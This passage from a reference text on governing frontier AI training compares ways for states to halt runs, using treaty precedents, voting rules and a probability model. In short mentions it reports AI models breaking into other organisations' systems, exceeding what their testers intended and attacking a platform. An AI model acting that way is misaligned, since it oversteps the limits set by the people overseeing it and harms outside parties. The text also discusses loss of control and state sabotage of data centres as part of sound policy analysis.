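| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Agreed | Not mentioned |
| Limits on training, or a right to halt it | None | None |

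Bessent also gave two versions of the military pledge. The broader one covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower one covers only the launch of major operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge extends a principle that Xi and President Biden endorsed in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both pledges restrict how armed forces use finished AI systems, so a state could honor both and still train models of any size.

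The incident channel would carry only warnings. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Chinese officials did not answer American calls on an older hotline after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders decide on a response, which may take days or longer, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Under a rule that required consent for training to continue, a delay that long could stop American training by accident.

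### What Trump, Xi and the speakers at the UN wanted

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He named the US Department of Justice as the country's guardrail. An authority that had a foreign member and voted on American training would be close to what Trump had rejected at the UN.

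The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted Xi's remark that AI should always stay under human control as a sign of some willingness to set boundaries. But human control does not imply foreign control, because a government can say that humans are in charge whether it supervises its laboratories or lets companies supervise themselves. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, writing about military AI, has urged the two countries to agree on a definition of human control so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also proposed red lines around nuclear systems, but neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

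China also objects to the people asking for restraint. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, as Lim (2026) reported in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Amodei wants to cooperate with China but also to keep it from becoming the leading AI power, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that a halt designed on those principles would preserve the American lead.

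Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, said AI must demonstrably remain under human control. The panel had warned in July that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Amodei's and Altman's proposals would help states see what others were doing, but would not let one state stop another's training.

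Some speakers worried more about who would control the restraints on AI. Pakistan's foreign minister supported human judgement and control over AI, but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's models attacked the platform in the summer, safeguards on closed American models blocked Delangue's staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model. Countries with views like these might support a halt but would not want Washington and Beijing alone to control it.

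### Off switches at home

Governments have been more willing to consider shutdown powers that remain under national control, like the one in the kill-switch bill before the US Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would go further by barring companies from releasing an advanced model unless they joined a federal testing programme. Companies that broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

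Even a domestic shutdown requirement is hard to pass. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training and all the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The same objection would apply to most of the proposed treaties, which also set their limits in FLOP.

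The European Union has accepted a limited form of outside authority. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. No member state can veto the decision. But the power applies to models on the European market, wherever they were trained. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the 27 governments agreed mainly to a joint power over other countries' products.

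Britain has refused a much weaker commitment. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration was not binding, so Britain was objecting to vagueness as much as to restraint. It could in principle accept a more exact agreement, but its national security concern would be harder to satisfy if foreign inspectors or keyholders were involved.

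### Giving up a lead

The American government's clearest reason to refuse a foreign veto is that it thinks the United States is winning. Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). According to Bessent, American laboratories' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and China is probably many years behind in building its own chips.

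Supporters of a shared veto answer that neither country would fall behind because China and the United States could each stop the other's training runs, but this is true only if both need permission at the same time. Suppose each must approve the other's runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, and that China's largest run so far has used 2 × 10²⁶. The next larger American run would need Chinese approval immediately, while Chinese developers could increase their computation fivefold before they needed American approval. If Chinese runs grew fivefold a year, China would have a working veto a year before the United States did.

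A lower threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would remove the difference, because the next large run in either country would need the other's permission. But the United States would have to submit many runs that its companies now consider routine, while China would submit fewer. The United States gives up more under either threshold, so it would want something else in return, such as evidence that China was not secretly training a rival model.

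China's official accounts of the summits do not mention any request for a veto, although the lagging state should find the exchange attractive because it would gain power over a programme it could not match. China has instead asked for chips. Loosening American export controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, and disputes over AI chips were still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

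China's priorities make sense if it expects to catch up. A veto is useful to a country that is behind but becomes a burden once the gap closes, and extra chips would help close it. Stalin faced a similar choice when he was offered the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union had the most to gain from controls on the American nuclear programme, but he would not submit his own programme to them and kept building a bomb.

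### Inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah

Secrecy is a second reason to refuse. A government cannot judge whether to approve a foreign training run without learning a good deal about it, and AI companies guard their methods closely. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Both governments would therefore be giving foreign officials access to technology they regard as military.

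They have done so before with nuclear missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many because, in exchange, the United States removed missiles from West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

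The treaty's inspections were far more intrusive than anything Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in all. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and checked large vehicles as they left. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant at Magna, Utah. A similar team at the gates of a data centre could count the chips going in and out, but could not tell what they were computing.

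For years, American negotiators demanded the right to inspect almost any Soviet site. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government became willing to accept very broad inspections in 1987, American officials worried about Soviet inspectors visiting their own laboratories and intelligence sites, and they reduced the demand to listed places. American officials might be equally uncomfortable if China agreed to inspections of every large data centre.

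The INF Treaty is good evidence that secrecy need not prevent an agreement, even between enemies, but weaker evidence that a great power would accept a veto. The two governments settled in the text which missiles were banned, and inspectors only checked whether the missiles were gone. Soviet officials never had to approve an American missile or give a reason for refusing one. A fixed limit on training, checked by inspectors, would resemble this treaty, but a rule requiring Beijing to sign a licence for each American run would not.

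Either side could leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on six months' notice. The United States did so in 2019, after concluding that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. The right to leave made joining less dangerous, and governments would probably insist on a similar right in an AI agreement.

### Sixty-seven senators

To accept a foreign veto by treaty, an American president would also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate has approved several treaties that let foreigners inspect American weapons sites.

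| Treaty | Year of vote | What foreigners could do in the United States | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Inspect listed missile sites and monitor a factory | 93 | 5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Inspect declared sites, and others on a challenge | 74 | 26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | Inspect a suspected test if 30 of 51 states agreed | 48 | 51 |
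| New START (limits on long-range nuclear weapons) | 2010 | Make up to 18 inspections a year at nuclear bases | 71 | 26 |

The test-ban treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed in the Senate. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small explosions and feared that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. The United States had already gone seven years without a nuclear test, so the Senate was refusing to make permanent a restraint the country was observing by choice. Similarly, if AI companies slow down voluntarily, as Altman says OpenAI has, that is no reason to expect senators to make a slowdown binding.

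Foreign inspection alone cannot explain the defeat, since much the same Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention itself does not contain. If Congress treated an AI treaty the same way, the United States could ratify a treaty that gave China a veto and keep the right, under its own law, to ignore that veto.

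A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment, as Trump did with the incident channel. This is quicker, but the next president can drop the commitment, as Trump did when he left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary law, with simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1994 for US membership in the World Trade Organization.

The WTO comes closer than any arms treaty to binding the United States to decisions it opposes. Its rulings on trade disputes take effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject them, so a losing country cannot block them. The United States accepted this system for about two decades, on matters worth billions of dollars. After losing a number of cases, it came to dislike the results and began to block the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeal body has had too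 few judges to work, so a country can now avoid a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Even a ruling that takes effect only permits other countries to raise tariffs and cannot shut down an American industry.

### Permission as a bargaining chip

The United States and China already use their power over each other's supplies to win concessions. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need licences for a wide range of products containing rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After the two presidents met in South Korea later that month, China suspended most of the new rules for a year and the United States cut some tariffs.

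A licence for AI chips would offer the same kind of leverage, and governments would be more tempted to use it the more other disputes they had. In Shenzhen, the presidents discussed AI, trade and Taiwan in a single meeting. If American data centres had needed China's approval that week, Beijing could have delayed it until Washington said more about Taiwan, and given AI safety as the reason.

Mutual vetoes would discourage a government from withholding its signature to win concessions, because the United States could respond by withholding its own. The rare-earths dispute partly supports that argument, since each side could hurt the other and they settled within weeks. But they settled by trading concessions, so the threat had worked. Requiring states to give evidence for every refusal would make such bargaining more obvious, though a determined government could usually find some evidence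 of danger in a frontier model.

### A danger to both countries

The main argument for accepting a veto is that a state would benefit from some of the halts it opposed, because a model that escaped human control would threaten its makers as well as their rivals. In September, Chinese experts made this point about the American wish to stay ahead, arguing in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that a "winner" could not escape AI's risks.

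The incidents of 2026 make the danger look less confined to one country. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems or went beyond what their testers intended. The list also includes Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The American and Chinese governments therefore each have reason to want some control over the other's laboratories, and to think their own might need stopping.

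Whether this persuades a government depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Trump has dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so highly in global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

Nuclear history suggests that fear can change minds, but slowly. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and that August they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They first limited long-range missiles in 1972, and their inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases only in 1988. They never gave each other a veto over using or building weapons.

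The United States and China have just agreed to set up an AI safety channel, which puts them at the hotline stage on that scale. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it created. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI companies release new models every few months, so a process that took 25 years to reach inspections would be far too slow to govern the training runs that worry Amodei and Bengio.

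### The threat of sabotage

Washington's rivals may already have a veto over its AI projects, whether or not it agrees to give them one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argued that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by spying on the laboratory and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort they could bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states would not try to dominate in this way because they would all expect to be sabotaged.

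Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They regard it as both a description of the present and a proposal. To make it safer, they want governments to state clearly what they would respond to, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

MAIM resembles a rule under which any single state can stop a training run. It would not require states to give up sovereignty or trust foreign chips, and it would not need a Senate vote. If the argument is right, the United States would also give up less by accepting a formal veto than it seems, because American developers would not be free to train whatever they liked even if it refused.

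Critics doubt that the threat is strong enough. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by three analysts at the RAND Corporation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, at a project that might be years from success or might never work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argued that rivals could easily misjudge when to strike. They can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough in training methods may leave no trace that a satellite or spy would notice, so a state could miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

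Supporters can reply that deterrence does not require certainty, since a company might hesitate to build a $50 billion data centre if there were even a modest chance that China would wreck it. They can also say that doubts about what rivals can see are a reason to share more information, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends.

States have attacked each other's nuclear programmes, but mostly when the target was much weaker. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Great powers have been more careful with each other. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and Soviet officials hinted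 at an attack in 1969. Neither government went ahead.

The attacks on Iran also had limited results. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had damaged, and three months after the bombing, inspectors could not account for its highly enriched uranium. An AI project might recover faster than a nuclear one, because a developer can resume training from saved copies of the model on other chips. An attacker would have to destroy a large share of the country's computing power to do more than delay the project.

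The informal veto probably exists, but it is weakest between the United States and China, where it would matter most. It would also be a bad way to run a halt, because a state that had sabotaged a training run could not offer a procedure for resuming it, and the victim would have good reason to restart in secret. Sisson warns that after an AI-enabled cyberattack, a country might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack or lost control of its own system, and might have only minutes to decide.

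## The voting rules compared on one decision

A state can stop a rival's training run on its own by sabotaging the data centre. A treaty could also let any one member halt a run, or it could require several members to agree. Requiring more votes makes members less likely to halt a harmless run by mistake, but more likely to miss a dangerous one.

The illustrative model below, made for this reference, quantifies that trade-off. Its probabilities are assumptions, so the differences between the rules matter more than the exact percentages.

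### Five states and one training run

Five states must decide whether to halt a training run. If the run is dangerous, each state has a 0.7 probability of seeing the danger. If the run is harmless, each has a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm. The states judge independently, and each votes to halt if it believes the run is dangerous.

If each of n states votes to halt with probability p, the probability that exactly j of them do so is

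C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j states from n. When a halt needs three votes, the probability of halting a dangerous run is the sum of the probabilities of three, four and five votes:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or about 84%.

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a harmless run | Chance of at least one mistaken halt in ten harmless runs |
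|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 97% | 8% | 57% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Requiring two votes instead of one is worthwhile, because the states miss about another 3% of dangerous runs but avoid four-fifths of the mistaken halts. Requiring five votes instead of four is not, because mistaken halts are already very rare with four, and the chance of stopping a dangerous run falls from 53% to 17%.

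The choice between requiring two votes and three depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous run than to halt a harmless one. Suppose one run in a hundred is dangerous. Lowering the requirement from three votes to two catches another 13.2% of dangerous runs but halts another 7.3% of harmless ones, which are 99 times as common. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous run is at least 99 × 0.0729 ÷ 0.1323, or about 55, times as bad as halting a harmless one. Similarly, a one-vote requirement is best only if missing a dangerous run is more than about 1,150 times as bad. Two governments could therefore accept every number in the table and still want different rules, if one fears extinction and the other mainly fears lost revenue.

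These figures assume that every state votes. If each state had a 10% chance of being absent and stopping a run required three votes, the states would halt 73% of dangerous runs and 0.6% of harmless ones. If continuing a run required three signatures, absences would count towards a halt, and the states would halt 87% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones.

### When the host always refuses

The state that hosts a run has the most to lose from a halt. Suppose it always votes to continue, whatever the evidence. The votes to halt must then come from the other four states. If a halt requires three votes, the chance of halting a dangerous run falls from 84% to 65%. If a halt requires all five, the states never halt a dangerous run.

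A rival might also vote to halt every run in the host country, dangerous or not. The last two columns of the table add such a rival, so only three states judge the evidence.

| Votes needed to halt | Host refuses: dangerous run halted | Host refuses: harmless run halted | Host refuses, rival always votes to halt: dangerous run halted | Host refuses, rival always votes to halt: harmless run halted |
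|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 5% | 97% | 27% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.4% | 78% | 3% |
| 4 | 24% | 0.01% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 5 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

With one hostile state, the two-vote rule looks much worse, since any one of the three remaining states can supply the second vote for a mistaken halt. The three-vote rule holds up better because the host's vote and the hostile state's vote roughly cancel out. If the five keyholders included both the United States and China, the drafters of a treaty would have to plan for this case.

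Barring the host from voting would make a halt easier to pass only if the treaty also lowered the number of votes needed, because a host that cannot vote adds nothing to the count, just like one that votes to continue. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accused state from voting and leaves its threshold unchanged, but there the vote is to cancel an inspection, so the accused loses a vote it could have cast to cancel.

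The host can also affect what the other states see. If it kept inspectors out and each other state's chance of recognising a danger fell from 0.7 to 0.5, a three-vote rule would halt only 31% of dangerous runs, while a two-vote rule would still halt 69%.

#### Voting to resume

A halt that passes may not last. Suppose the states have halted a dangerous run and vote each month on whether to let it resume, which requires the support of three of the five states. The host always votes to resume, so training restarts if at least two of the other four miss the danger, which has a 35% chance of happening at each vote. If the states judged the danger independently each month, the halt would have only a 28% chance of surviving three monthly votes.

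If resuming took four votes, the chance of a halt surviving three ballots would rise to 77%. Requiring the extra vote would rarely keep a harmless run halted, since the states would release one on the first ballot 95% of the time. Real governments remember last month's evidence, so a halt's chance of surviving repeated ballots would probably fall more slowly than it does here. But the host could keep requesting new ballots until it won one.

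### Shared intelligence and allied votes

In this model, five votes are more reliable than one because each state makes mistakes independently. In practice, governments share intelligence. In February 2003, the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying largely on one informant whom German intelligence had interviewed. The informant had made the story up. If five governments had believed it and voted accordingly, they would all have made the same mistake, and their five votes would have been no more reliable than one.

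If all five states always relied on the same report, they would halt 70% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones, no matter how many votes were required. If they shared a report half the time, a three-vote rule would halt 77% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones. A unanimity rule would halt 43% of dangerous runs, compared with 17% when they never shared one, because states with the same evidence agree more often.

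Allies may also vote together for political reasons. The Security Council, for example, split exactly the same way in both of its September 2025 votes on sanctions relief for Iran. If three of the five states share their intelligence and always vote together, and a halt needs three votes, those three states decide whether a halt happens.

| Three votes needed to halt | Dangerous run halted | Harmless run halted |
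|---|---|---|
| All five states judge independently | 84% | 0.9% |
| Three allies judge and vote as one | 70% | 10% |
| The same, with the run in a country outside the alliance | 70% | 10% |
| The same, with the run in an allied country that its partners protect | Never | Never |

The other two states' votes never affect the outcome, so they cannot stop the alliance's training runs, though the alliance can stop theirs. The Soviet Union had roughly this fear in 1946, and China would have the same reason to object if the other keyholders were the United States and three of its allies.

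Raising the requirement to four votes would force the allies to persuade at least one outsider. It would cut mistaken halts from 10% to 2% while still halting 64% of dangerous runs, as long as the host judged honestly. But the two outsiders could then protect each other by both refusing to vote for a halt, so a threshold alone cannot make up for a badly balanced list of keyholders.

### Weighted votes with a blocking share

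States could have different numbers of votes. Such weighted voting is usual in international lending but less so in security, where organisations more often require unanimity, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI.

#### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. An amendment to its charter must be accepted by three-fifths of its members, together holding 85% of the votes (IMF, *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*). The United States has about 16.5% (GlobalCapital, *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*), so the other members cannot amend the charter without it. The Congressional Research Service (2026)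 notes that at some international lenders the United States is the only country with such a veto.

A country can use this kind of veto without voting against anything. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in quotas, the sums members pay in. Changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the United States must have supported the increase. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). China, Japan and Germany were among them, but the United States was not, and the others could not reach 85% without it. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent, which had the same effect as refusing. The IMF moved the deadline to May 2026 and then to 15 November, according to Ethiopian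 Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

Weights also become outdated, and the states that benefit from them can resist a correction. If the IMF strictly applied its own formula, the American share of the votes would fall to 13.99% and the Chinese share would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, according to researchers at Boston University. Neither country could then block a decision that requires 85% of the votes on its own. The researchers call this a non-starter in current negotiations.

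A very high threshold has a drawback even for the state it protects. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites findings by the economist Dennis Leech that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. Leech also found that American voting power, measured by how often a country's vote could change the result, falls steeply as the threshold rises. With a higher threshold, more groups of smaller members can also block a decision, so the largest member is less likely to get its own proposals through.

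#### Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, gave members votes according to their expected use of the system. The United States started with about 60%, and the agreement capped newcomers' shares so that the country would always keep more than half, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). That let the United States win an ordinary majority vote alone.

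The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set a higher threshold for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the choice of satellite. Supporters together needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States, the largest member, therefore needed some European support, and the other members could not act without the United States.

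If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the margin for some urgent decisions fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. A halt could use a similar falling threshold. Resuming training might require four of five votes in the first 60 days and three afterwards, which would give investigators time without letting two states prolong the halt indefinitely.

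The European governments accepted American control because they lacked the technology for a rival system and the terms were temporary. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. The United States had given up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat for a proposed joint project to build AI that matches human experts. But Intelsat's founders were the United States and friendly countries, and they were voting on how to build something. The Soviet Union set up its own system, and a halt that left out China would likewise not stop Chinese training.

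#### Weights in the five-state model

Suppose the largest of the five states has 48% of the votes and the others have 13% each. Under an 85% rule, a halt needs the largest state and three others. Under Intelsat's 12.5-point rule, it needs the largest state and one other.

| Rule | Dangerous run halted | Harmless run halted | Dangerous run halted if the largest state hosts it and supports it | Dangerous run halted if a smaller state hosts it and supports it |
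|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% needed to halt | 46% | 0.04% | Never | 24% |
| Largest state's share plus 12.5 points needed to halt | 69% | 3% | Never | 68% |
| 85% needed to continue | 97% | 15% | 92% | 94% |

Both ways of voting for a halt exempt the largest state's own runs. In the last row, a run needs 85% of the vote to continue, so the largest state can stop anyone's run by refusing, and any two smaller states can stop the largest state's runs. A blocking share therefore protects a powerful country's developers only if the vote is on stopping them.

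The states would also have to agree on how to weight votes. Computing power is the closest equivalent to satellite use, the measure Intelsat used, but it would give the United States more than 70% of the votes. Weighting by population would favour India and China. Equal votes might suit smaller countries best, but Forethought's survey suggests that the lack of weighted voting helped keep the United States out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining.

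### A delegated executive

Governments could also leave individual decisions to an independent body and keep only the power to overrule it. The European Coal and Steel Community worked partly this way. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created it by treaty in 1951 to bring under common control the industries that had armed them against each other.

A High Authority of nine members ran the community. They decided by majority, could bind and fine companies directly, and were barred from taking instructions from their governments. A court could annul their decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss all nine members with a two-thirds vote.

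The governments kept more control over orders to cut production than over routine matters. In a "manifest crisis" the High Authority could impose production quotas on companies, but only with the assent of a council of ministers from the six states. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked for this assent and the ministers refused. In 1980 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers, obtained assent for compulsory steel quotas, which lasted until 1988.

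The treaty also made quotas easier to end than to impose. If the executive proposed ending them, they ended unless the ministers voted unanimously to keep them. If a single government proposed ending them, a simple majority of the ministers could keep them. A halt on AI training could copy this rule, so that no state could prolong the halt just by withholding its vote. The rule would also let the host force a vote on resuming training at any time.

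In the five-state model, suppose an executive with inspectors in the data centre recognises 90% of dangerous runs and raises false alarms about 5% of harmless ones. The executive can order a halt at once, and the states can cancel the halt if four of the five vote to do so. The host always votes to cancel, and the others do so when they see no danger. The halt then stands for 82% of dangerous runs and 0.3% of harmless ones. Under a rule requiring three votes for a halt, with the host refusing, the figures were 65% and 0.4%.

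That improvement comes entirely from better information. If the executive judged runs no more accurately than a single state, its halts would stand for 64% of dangerous runs and 0.5% of harmless ones, about the same as under the three-vote rule. The result also depends on how many states it takes to overrule the executive. If the host could cancel a halt alone, as either power probably could under the US–China draft, no halt would stand.

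An executive would also become a target in disputes between governments. If every state had to approve its members, one state could leave seats empty by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's appeal judges. Fixed terms, with members staying in office until their successors arrived, would make this harder. The United States and China also have no court they are willing to obey in a dispute over AI, unlike the six governments that agreed to form the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951.

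### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases on the same four questions. "Stop" means ending or preventing the activity named in the first column. The IMF and Intelsat rows show how those bodies' rules would work if states used them for a halt.

| Case and activity | If nobody acts | Who can stop it | Who can block the stop | Who can start or resume it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan: a dangerous nuclear plant | The Authority runs it | The Authority | No single state | The Authority |
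| Thor missiles: a launch | No launch | Either government | Nobody | Both governments together |
| Chemical weapons: a requested challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 Council members | 9 to 11 members, by not voting to cancel | Any member, with a new request |
| Nuclear test ban: an inspection | It does not start | 22 of 51 Council members, by not approving it | 30 members, by approving it | 30 members |
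| Iran snapback: sanctions relief, after a participant's notice | It ends after 30 days | One permanent member, or any 7 of 15 | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against |
| Operating licences, signed by 3 of 5 states: all work on the chips | The chips lock | Any 3, by refusing to sign | Any 3, by signing | Any 3 |
| FlexHEG: all work on the chips | The chips lock when the ruleset expires | Any 3 of 5, by refusing to sign | Any 3, by extending the ruleset | Any 3, by extending the ruleset |
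| FlexHEG: frontier training only | It continues until the ruleset expires | All 5 | Any 1 | All 5, unless the halt has an end date |
| US–China draft: a large run that has not begun | It does not start | Either power | Nobody | Both powers together |
| US–China draft: a run under way | It continues | The technical body | Either power, probably | The technical body, unless either power objects |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty: a risky model's training | It continues | AI safety institutes | Not settled | Not stated |
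| H20 chips, if China's allegation were true | The chips work | Whoever controls the switch | Nobody in China | Whoever controls the switch |
| US–China understandings of 2026: training | It continues | The home government | The home government | The home government |
| Sabotage: a rival's run | It continues | Any state able to attack it | The host, if its defences hold | The developer, from saved copies |
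| IMF rule: training | It continues | Members with 85% of the votes | The United States, or any group with more than 15% | Members with 85%, if lifting a halt needs the same majority |
| Intelsat rule: training | It continues | The largest member, with 12.5 points of support from others | The largest member, or most of the others together | The same majority, if lifting a halt needs it |
| Coal and Steel Community: production above a quota | It continues | The High Authority, with the ministers' assent | The ministers | The High Authority or any government, unless the ministers vote to keep the quotas |
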